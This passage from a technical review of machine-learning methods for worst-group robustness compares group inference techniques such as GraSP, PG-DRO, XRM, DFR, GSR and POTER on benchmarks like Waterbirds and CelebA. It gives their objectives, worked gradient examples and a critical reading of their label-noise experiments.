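EIIL needs a first model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this on coloured digits, where colour matched the recorded label 85% of the time in training but rarely in testing. With 25% of labels flipped, shape was less reliable than colour, so ERM learned colour and its test accuracy was 13.8%. EIIL, combined with a training method that penalizes differences between environments, reached 68.4%. With less than 10% label noise, ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) cautions that the standard benchmarks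 are simple binary tasks whose spurious features networks learn very early, so a suitable first model may be harder to get on other tasks.

Label noise helped EIIL on the digits, but that noise was unusually harmless. The colour followed the *recorded* label, so wrong labels were equally common in both environments. Flipping labels in Waterbirds leaves the backgrounds unchanged, so most flipped images move from the majority into the environment that holds the minority.

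### Carrying uncertainty forward

Both methods can be unsure where an example belongs. Some Waterbirds backgrounds, for instance, contain both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep this uncertainty by letting an example belong partly to several groups. If $Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method (PG-DRO) minimizes

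$$\max_g\Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Big\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

The second term is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues used. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is ordinary group DRO. Sohoni and colleagues' theory for George also needs probabilities between 0 and 1, because when clusters overlap, even unlimited data isn't enough to determine which group each example came from. A weighted average can still give an unbiased estimate of each group's loss.

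Ghosal and Li get the probabilities from a classifier that predicts the background, trained on a small set with group labels. With the validation set used as this small set, PG-DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO with labels on all the training data. These gaps are within the variation between runs, so the main benefit is that PG-DRO needs fewer labels. With group labels on only 5% of the validation set, about 60 images for Waterbirds, PG-DRO still reached 89.2%.

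However, small errors in the probabilities can add up. If the classifier gave each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water a 2% chance of being on land, those images would make up more than a quarter of the weight in the group of waterbirds on land.

PG-DRO's uncertainty also covers only the background, because the method takes the recorded class as given. If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", PG-DRO confidently assigns it to the smallest group. Each example's probabilities must sum to 1, so the method cannot treat any example as belonging to none of the groups.

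### How gradients separate examples with the same loss

GraSP (gradient space partitioning), introduced by Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, allows examples to belong to no group. It represents each example by the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters, which describes how training on that example would change them.

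For logistic regression the gradient has a simple form. Let the score be $w\cdot x+b$, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let the label $y$ be 0 or 1. The loss is $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, so the product is just $p-y$. The score changes with $w$ at rate $x$ and with $b$ at rate 1. The gradient is therefore

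$$f=(p-y)\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the prediction error times the input, with the error itself as an extra coordinate.

Suppose each image has two features, the bird (1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and the background (1 for water, −1 for land). A model ignores the bird and scores each image as 3 times the background value. The table shows three images with the recorded label "waterbird".

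| Image | Input | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 0.05 | (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 3.05 | (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95) |
| Landbird on land, wrong label | (−1, −1) | 3.05 | (0.95, 0.95, −0.95) |

The minority image and the mislabelled image have the same loss but different gradients, because the gradient includes the bird feature even though the model gives that feature no weight.

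Correctly classified examples shrink towards zero, whatever their features. If a majority group consists of several separate clusters, as in one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, those clusters merge near the origin instead of looking like separate groups. Misclassified examples keep nearly their full length, so a minority group with similar features stays together. An outlier with unusual features should end up on its own.

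### Density-based clustering

To use this structure, GraSP needs a clustering method that can leave examples out. It uses DBSCAN, which has two settings, a distance $\epsilon$ and a count $m$, and runs separately within each class:

1. Call an example a core example if at least $m$ others lie within distance $\epsilon$.
2. Join core examples that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other into one cluster, and keep extending it through their neighbours.
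3. Add any other example that lies within $\epsilon$ of a core example in the cluster.
4. Treat whatever remains as outliers.

GraSP discards these outliers and runs group DRO on the clusters. It measures the distance between two examples by the angle between their gradients, after subtracting the class's mean gradient from each. High-loss examples have large gradients, so they move this mean out of the majority's tight cluster. The majority and the minority then lie in different directions from the mean.

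### What GraSP achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested GraSP without group labels for training or choosing settings. Their synthetic dataset has 1,000 examples, and its contaminated version has 5% of the labels flipped. They added no outliers to COMPAS and CivilComments, which probably already contain some.

Each cell in the table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI), then worst-group accuracy. The ARI measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the groupings agree only as often as expected by chance.

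| Method | Synthetic | Synthetic, contaminated | Waterbirds | COMPAS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – / 66.7% | – / 53.3% | – / 60.8% | – / 47.1% | – / 46.6% |
| DORO | – / 66.7% | – / 60.0% | – / 58.9% | – / 47.1% | – / 49.1% |
| EIIL | −0.01 / 66.7% | 0.00 / 60.0% | 0.01 / 69.2% | 0.00 / 5.9% | 0.00 / 60.6% |
| George | 0.60 / 53.3% | 0.46 / 60.0% | 0.28 / 75.2% | 0.20 / 44.2% | 0.14 / 59.0% |
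| GraSP | 0.69 / 80.0% | 0.69 / 80.0% | 0.75 / 68.5% | 0.55 / 47.4% | 0.26 / 68.0% |
| Group DRO, true groups | – / 73.3% | – / 80.0% | – / 86.7% | – / 46.3% | – / 69.4% |

GraSP recovered the groups best on every dataset. Its use of gradients mattered, since on Waterbirds the same procedure applied to ordinary features had an ARI of 0.04 and a worst-group accuracy of 14.2%.

The accuracy results are less convincing. All the worst-group accuracies on the synthetic data are multiples of 1/15, which suggests the worst group had only 15 test examples. GraSP's lead over group DRO on the clean version would then amount to a single example. On COMPAS, GraSP beat ERM by 0.3 points. The clearest gain is on CivilComments, where GraSP came within 1.5 points of group DRO.

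Zeng and colleagues also contaminated Waterbirds by flipping 2% of the labels and blurring another 3% of the images or distorting their colours. Worst-group accuracy was 52.5% for ERM, 66.4% for DORO and 70.6% for EIIL. The reported results for GraSP and George match their CivilComments results to four digits, in both worst-group and average accuracy. This is probably a copying error, so their accuracy on contaminated Waterbirds is unknown.

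The clustering scores on that dataset are puzzling too. GraSP's ARI was 0.7453 both with and without contamination, and several other clustering methods also scored the same on both versions, which would be unlikely if the data had really changed. When Zeng and colleagues chose the settings using group labels on validation data, contamination lowered GraSP's ARI from 0.81 to 0.75, which is more believable. The best evidence that GraSP resists outliers therefore comes from the synthetic data.

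### What group recovery is worth

On clean Waterbirds, GraSP had by far the best ARI but a lower worst-group accuracy than George and EIIL, whose ARIs were hardly better than chance.

One reason is that the ARI counts pairs, and most pairs consist of two majority examples. If the waterbird class were split in half, with all 56 waterbirds on land in one half, the ARI within that class would be only about 0.01. Yet group DRO could raise the minority's share of the weight almost ninefold, from 1.2% under ERM to about 10%, by concentrating on that half. The cluster that Sohoni and colleagues found, with 19% precision and 91% recall, would have an ARI of about 0.18, although it allows a 16-fold increase in the minority's share.

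Missing a minority example usually harms training more than including a majority example in the inferred minority group. A missed minority example keeps its low weight, while extra weight on a correctly labelled majority example does little damage. GraSP can even delete minority examples if DBSCAN treats them as outliers, which may partly explain its modest accuracy on Waterbirds.

But EIIL's success doesn't show that accurate groups are unnecessary. Its accuracy on the worst COMPAS group was 5.9%, far below ERM's. Low precision is harmless only if the extra examples have correct labels, so precision matters much more when the data contains outliers.

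### Blurring the images

Two papers from August 2026 infer groups from other signals. Kumar looks for minority examples after the network has fitted the training set, when nearly all losses are close to zero. The method blurs each training image, which removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, but has to memorize the exceptions, and memorized predictions change more easily.

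The method then splits the images in each class by whether their prediction changed. It trains a second network on the resulting four pseudo-groups, sampling each equally often.

On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70% of the minority images, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (37%) belonged to a minority group. Even so, the pseudo-groups raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 13% of the training weight, which was enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Sampling the true groups equally gave 85.8%.

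These results come from one dataset and one run, with no outliers added. The theory predicts that the method would also flag outliers, since a network has to memorize wrong labels too. If 10% of the labels were wrong and blurring changed the prediction on 70% of those images, the flagged mislabelled images would outnumber the flagged minority images by about two to one. Kumar's argument that false positives do little harm holds only for correctly labelled images.

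### Prototype margins

ProME, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, creates groups from the model that it is training instead of a separate first model. After a short period of ERM, it averages the features of each class to get a prototype $\mu_c$. Each example's margin is

$$s=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}),$$

which measures how much closer its features $\phi(x)$ are to the prototype of its recorded class than to the other one. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with a penalty on differences between the two halves. It then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels, weighting the groups equally, and uses group labels again to choose among saved versions of the network.

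Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The margins seem to contribute little to these results. In controlled runs on Waterbirds, four variants had accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting the last layer, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. Removing the penalty gave 90.7%, slightly more than keeping it (90.3%).

The margin also contains no more information than the loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the margin $s$ is the model's score for the recorded class multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The logistic loss is therefore $\log(1+e^{-s/\tau})$, so a low margin means a high loss. In the controlled runs, splitting by loss did slightly better (91.6%).

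The main experiments add no outliers, but mislabelled examples would mostly fall in the low-margin half. With 10% label noise, they could make up nearly 20% of that half, and correctly labelled minority examples about 9%. The median split mixes both groups with ordinary examples, so it should amplify noise less than an error set does, but it also helps the minority less.

### Outliers that form clusters

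Of these methods, only GraSP has a step designed to remove outliers. *Gradient Subgroup Scanning for Distributionally and Outlier Robust Models* (Jung, 2022), a thesis that preceded GraSP, states the assumption behind this step, which is that gradients are similar within a group and more random among outliers. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly use unusual gradients to find harmful training examples. The assumption is reasonable for corrupted files because each is damaged in its own way.

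It is less reasonable for wrong labels, even random ones. In the table of gradients above, all mislabelled landbirds on land have the same gradient. Flipping 2% of the Waterbirds labels would move about 70 landbirds on land into the waterbird class, which would have about 55 genuine waterbirds on land. Real features vary more than the table suggests, but if the two sets are about equally dense, any DBSCAN setting that clusters the genuine minority will also cluster the mislabelled images.

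Separating them perfectly would then make matters worse. Suppose the 70 mislabelled images form their own pseudo-group, and the model can't distinguish them from the 3,428 correctly labelled landbirds on land. If it gives all of these images a probability $p$ of being landbirds, the loss is $-\log p$ on the correctly labelled group and $-\log(1-p)$ on the mislabelled one. ERM would set $p$ to 0.98, but group DRO minimizes the larger loss, so it sets $p$ to ½ and the model does no better than chance on the largest group in the dataset.

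Systematic label errors can also form clusters. Roughly 48 training images in Waterbirds show meadowlarks or wood-pewees labelled as waterbirds, nearly all with water backgrounds. A first model that relies on the background predicts these wrong labels, so the images have gradients close to zero and stay in the majority cluster. A model that recognises the birds would have large, similar gradients on about 24 images of each species, enough to form a cluster if $m$ is 10 or 20.

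Density doesn't distinguish such a cluster from a neglected minority, but a person could look through 24 pictures of meadowlarks in a minute and see that the label is wrong.

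## How much group information the methods still use

A person who inspects a suspicious cluster adds knowledge that the training data doesn't contain. Many of the methods described so far also rely on such knowledge, though less visibly. They train without group labels but use a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

### Thirty epochs to choose from

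In the DORO experiments on CelebA, each training run saved 30 models, one per epoch. The published accuracies are for the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The DORO team also tried three selection rules that need no group labels: the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR and the lowest CVaR-DORO risk. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each rule, with α and ε fixed.

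| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

When the epoch is chosen by average accuracy, CVaR-DORO loses 27 points and its entire lead over ERM. ERM does best under all three label-free rules. These results may still overstate how well CVaR-DORO does without group labels, because its α and ε had already been chosen by worst-group accuracy.

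Part of the explanation is probably that worst-group accuracy varies so much during training. In a similar CVaR-DORO run, its standard deviation across epochs was 16.8 points. If the 30 values were independent and normally distributed, the best would on average be about two standard deviations, or 34 points, above the mean. The real advantage is smaller, since neighbouring epochs have similar accuracy and a small validation group predicts test accuracy imperfectly. But selecting the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy still helps more when that accuracy varies more. ERM had a standard deviation of 8.6 points and lost only eight points when the epoch was selected by average accuracy.

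Differences in protocol also make results hard to compare across papers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average features of each group and penalize the classifier for relying on differences between groups of the same class. This requires group labels on all the training data. They report 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 90.3% for the next best method, but they take many of the other results from earlier papers. They list group DRO at 78.6%, while Jo and colleagues report 90.6% for the same method and dataset. That 12-point gap makes the 0.9-point lead weak evidence that Park and Kim's method is better.

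Park and colleagues also tried their method with groups inferred by EIIL instead of human labels. On coloured digits, its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO on the same inferred groups. This gap was smaller than the variation between runs. EIIL's groups matched the true ones for over 95% of the digits, so this was an easy case for group inference.

### Selection rules that need no group labels

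No label-free rule works for every possible set of groups, so a useful rule has to assume something about the groups. Hu and colleagues' result on the 0-1 loss implies that ranking models by accuracy on their worst examples is the same as ranking them by average accuracy. For any other rule, one can define groups on which the model it picks does no better than the model with the highest average accuracy.

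One option is to select models by worst-class accuracy, as Evidential Alignment does. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, note that Yang and colleagues found this kind of criterion surprisingly effective when group labels are missing. How well it works depends on the group proportions in the validation set. Kumar's Waterbirds network was right on 57.3% of waterbirds on land and 93.6% of waterbirds on water. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds, so the network's worst-class accuracy there would be about 75%, and a model with 85% accuracy on every group would correctly be selected over it. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, Kumar's network would have a worst-class accuracy of 92% and would be selected instead.

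Another approach is to infer groups in the validation data too. GraSP, for example, selects its settings using its own pseudo-groups. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), from *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), was designed to provide labels for both training and validation data:

1. Train two "twin" networks, each on a random half of the training data.
2. When one twin confidently contradicts the recorded label of an image it has not trained on, make the other twin imitate that mistake. This pushes both towards the spurious correlation.
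3. Choose the twins' settings by the number of imitated mistakes, which requires no group labels.
4. Use the twins' mistakes to assign every training and validation example to an environment.

XRM takes about as long as one ERM run. According to *Discovering environments with XRM*, methods that use the environments XRM discovers perform as well as they do with human-annotated ones.

Wrong labels in the validation set could badly mislead this kind of selection. Suppose the twins predict from the background alone, 5% of images are minority examples, and a random 10% of labels are wrong. About two thirds of the images on which the twins contradict the recorded label are then mislabelled, so a perfect bird classifier would agree with only 32% of the recorded labels in this environment. A model that guessed at random would agree with 50% in both environments, so selection by worst-environment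 accuracy would rank it above the perfect classifier.

### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Some methods use a small labelled set openly and train on it. The simplest is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. It assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the birds, but that its last layer relies too much on the background. The original version works as follows:

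1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
2. Take half of the validation set, keep every example from the smallest group, and randomly cut each of the other groups to the same size.
3. Refit only the last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty on the size of its weights.
4. Repeat with ten random subsets and average the results. Use the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty.

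LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the benefit requires group labels. They compared balancing the groups with balancing only the classes, which uses no group labels, even to choose settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments has only four groups here, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

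| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refitting without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refitting with balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refitting with balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes works almost as well as using group labels on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but group labels add 13 points on CelebA. The Waterbirds result depends heavily on its unusual validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups.

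A fairer test of label-free training sets aside 5% of the training data for refitting. LaBonte and colleagues found that refitting this way raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. They leave open why refitting helps when the data set aside is as unbalanced as the rest. For Waterbirds, they report 72.4% in one table, no better than class-balanced ERM (72.6%), and 77.4% in another, which they describe as the best result from four ways of splitting the data.

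A few minority examples can give much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy over ERM, but this varies by dataset. In one experiment on CelebA, a refitting set with 92 images from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When blond women replaced all but 23 of the blond men, accuracy was still 78.2%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement. On Waterbirds, a quarter of the minority images gave only 7% of the improvement.

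LaBonte and colleagues also introduced SELF. The version that performed best overall picks held-out examples on which the final network disagrees with an earlier snapshot of itself, rather than misclassified examples. It needs class labels only for the selected examples (as few as 20), and reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. Those results depend on group labels for half of the validation set, which LaBonte and colleagues used to choose the number of examples, the learning rate and the snapshot, although Qiao and colleagues list SELF among the methods that use no group labels.

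This tuning may matter as much as how SELF picks its examples. When LaBonte and colleagues picked held-out examples at random but still tuned with group labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for untuned refitting on all of the held-out data. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the random version varied a lot between runs and adjusts the existing layer instead of retraining it. SELF seems to need few group labels for tuning. In their tests, it still performed well with 1% of them, which is six images for Waterbirds.

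### Weighting examples by their influence

DFR trains its last layer only on the labelled set, which may be small. Group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), from Qiao and colleagues, instead uses the labelled set to decide how much weight to give other examples. It trains a network on 90% of the training data and refits the last layer on the remaining 10%, which has no group labels. GSR searches for the example weights that lead to the lowest worst-group loss on half of the validation set, and uses the other half to choose settings.

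To do this, it has to know how the target loss would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight. At the optimum of the weighted loss, the gradients balance, so their weighted sum is zero (counting the penalty on the parameters). An increase of $\delta$ in the weight of example $i$ adds $\delta\nabla\ell_i$ to this sum. To restore the balance, the parameters must move by $-\delta H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. The target loss therefore changes at the rate

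$$\frac{dL_{\text{target}}}{dw_i}=-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

This quantity is called an influence function. The calculation is exact for a last layer with a penalty on its squared parameters, because that problem is strictly convex, and it takes little compute because the layer has few parameters. GSR computes the influence separately for each target group and gives more importance to groups with higher losses, as group DRO does. It then adjusts the sample weights, sets negative ones to zero, refits the layer and repeats.

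Influence can distinguish between examples that have the same loss. The model that uses only the background has a loss of 3.05 both on a waterbird on land and on a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird. If the target is half waterbirds on land and half landbirds on water, the average target gradient is (−0.95, 0.95, 0). With $H$ left out for simplicity, the inner product of this gradient with that of the waterbird on land is 1.8, so giving that image more weight lowers the target loss. The inner product with the gradient of the mislabelled image is zero, so giving that image more weight does not lower the target loss.

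On clean data, GSR and DFR had the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (92.9%). GSR scored lower than DFR on CelebA (87.0% against 88.3%) but higher on MultiNLI (78.5% against 74.7%) and CivilComments (71.7% against 70.1%). Leaving out $H$ lowered GSR's accuracy on Waterbirds to 87.5%.

Qiao and colleagues then flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data used for refitting. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority images got weights close to zero. This is good evidence that a clean target can filter noisy data, but the test is milder than it sounds. The refitting set has 479 images, so 40% noise affects about 190 labels, or 4% of the training set. The network had learned from clean labels, and the target of about 600 images was also clean. Someone with such a target could avoid the noisy labels by refitting the layer on the target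 instead, as DFR does.

### POTER's reference set

POTER, the optimal transport method from Jo and colleagues, also relies on clean images with group labels, but uses them to weight the whole training set before training. On Waterbirds, the standard version uses all 599 minority images in the validation set as its reference (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land), while the training set has only 240 minority images.

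For each class, POTER finds the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images with the same label. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving training image $i$ to reference image $j$ is the squared distance between their features, which come from a network pretrained on a general image collection. Keeping the classes separate prevents a landbird on water from matching a waterbird on water just because they share a background. With $n$ training images and $m$ reference images in a class, the dual of this problem is

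$$\max_{f,g}\ \frac1n\sum_i f_i+\frac1m\sum_j g_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i+g_j\le C_{ij}.$$

The number $f_i$ is the dual potential of training image $i$. It measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight, so a low value means that the training set has too few images like it. POTER gives each image a weight proportional to

$$w_i\propto e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. It then gives both classes the same total weight, caps the largest weights, and trains one network with ERM on images sampled in proportion to their weights.

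The two-feature example shows why this can resist label noise. Suppose all the reference images for the waterbird class are waterbirds on land, at the point (1, −1). Then $f_i$ is, up to a constant, the squared distance to that point. The table shows the results for images with the recorded label "waterbird" when τ is 2.

| Training image | Features | Potential | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
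| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on land, wrong label | (−1, −1) | 4 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water, wrong label | (−1, 1) | 8 | 0.02 |

The mislabelled landbird on land now has a seventh of the minority image's weight.

In this example, distance would work as well as transport, but the two differ when the reference contains more than one kind of image. Suppose the reference images are all waterbirds, half on water and half on land, while the training images are 90% waterbirds on water and 10% waterbirds on land. Every training image has a reference image at distance zero, so a rule based on the nearest distance would treat them all alike. Transport has to move some of the waterbirds on water to the land images, which makes the potential of the waterbirds on water 4 higher than that of the waterbirds on land. On the real Waterbirds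 data, weights based on distances to the nearest reference images gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER.

### The noise experiments

Jo and colleagues first flipped the labels of random images throughout the training set. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% / 89.3% | 72.9% / 66.9% | 54.3% / 59.5% | 52.2% / 54.8% |
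| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% / 80.9% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.2% / 67.7% | 52.9% / 58.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour correction | 91.0% / 83.9% | 82.4% / 80.0% | 74.7% / 78.1% | 68.9% / 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% / 90.4% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 87.9% / 82.8% | 85.3% / 78.2% |

Nearest-neighbour correction did much better at 30% noise (86.9% on Waterbirds) when Stromberg and colleagues trained the network itself on clean labels. Here the noise affected the whole process, so the correction evidently depends heavily on features learned from clean data.

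In the second experiment, the noise affected only the minority groups. When 60% of their labels were flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5% for nearest-neighbour correction and 78.3% for POTER. On CelebA, it was 63.7% and 84.8%. A vote among neighbours can't work at that noise level because most of the labels in a minority group are wrong. If an image's 11 nearest neighbours all belong to its group, the majority label is wrong about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the original labels.

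POTER's results are impressive, but the comparison favours POTER. In the second experiment, the noise affected 3% of the training labels and left about 96 minority images correctly labelled. POTER had 599 clean minority images in its reference set, so it had the information that the noise had destroyed. The other methods could use the validation set to choose settings, but not to compute the weights. A fairer comparison would include DFR or GSR, which use clean labelled images directly.

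The reference also differed between the experiments. It contained only minority images when the noise was confined to minority groups, but equal numbers of minority and majority images from each class when the noise was random. Someone with a real dataset may not know which kind of noise it has.

POTER's lead is also smaller in some other comparisons. At 30% random noise, END had worst-group accuracies of 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA without a reference set, although these figures come from Oh and colleagues' own experiments. On CivilComments with the same noise, POTER (63.1%), nearest-neighbour correction (62.9%) and automatic feature reweighting (63.3%) were almost equal. As with JTT, class balancing seems to account for most of the gain on that dataset.

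### A small, noisy or incomplete reference

Jo and colleagues also weakened the reference set on Waterbirds, using the original training labels:

- With a quarter of the reference images, worst-group accuracy was 91.1%, about the same as with all of them. With a tenth, or about 60 images, it was 89.8%.
- Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the reference labels reduced it to 87.9%, 85.7% and 82.5%. Because the reference has far more landbirds than waterbirds, 30% noise means that about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds.
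- With no group labels at all, the whole validation set served as the reference and average accuracy decided the settings. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%.

The method therefore doesn't need a large or perfect reference. But the version without group labels benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. If the validation images had the same proportions as the training images, the reference would share the imbalance POTER is supposed to correct. These tests also don't show what happens when the training labels and the reference are both noisy, which is likely if the same people labelled both.

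Jo and colleagues did not test a reference that lacks a group, and they describe this as an open problem. If the standard reference had no waterbirds on land, the waterbird class would have no reference images, and POTER could not compute weights for it. If the reference for that class contained only waterbirds on water, at (1, 1) in the two-feature example, a correctly labeled waterbird on land would have a potential of 4. A landbird on water mislabeled as a waterbird would also have a potential of 4, so POTER would give both the same weight.
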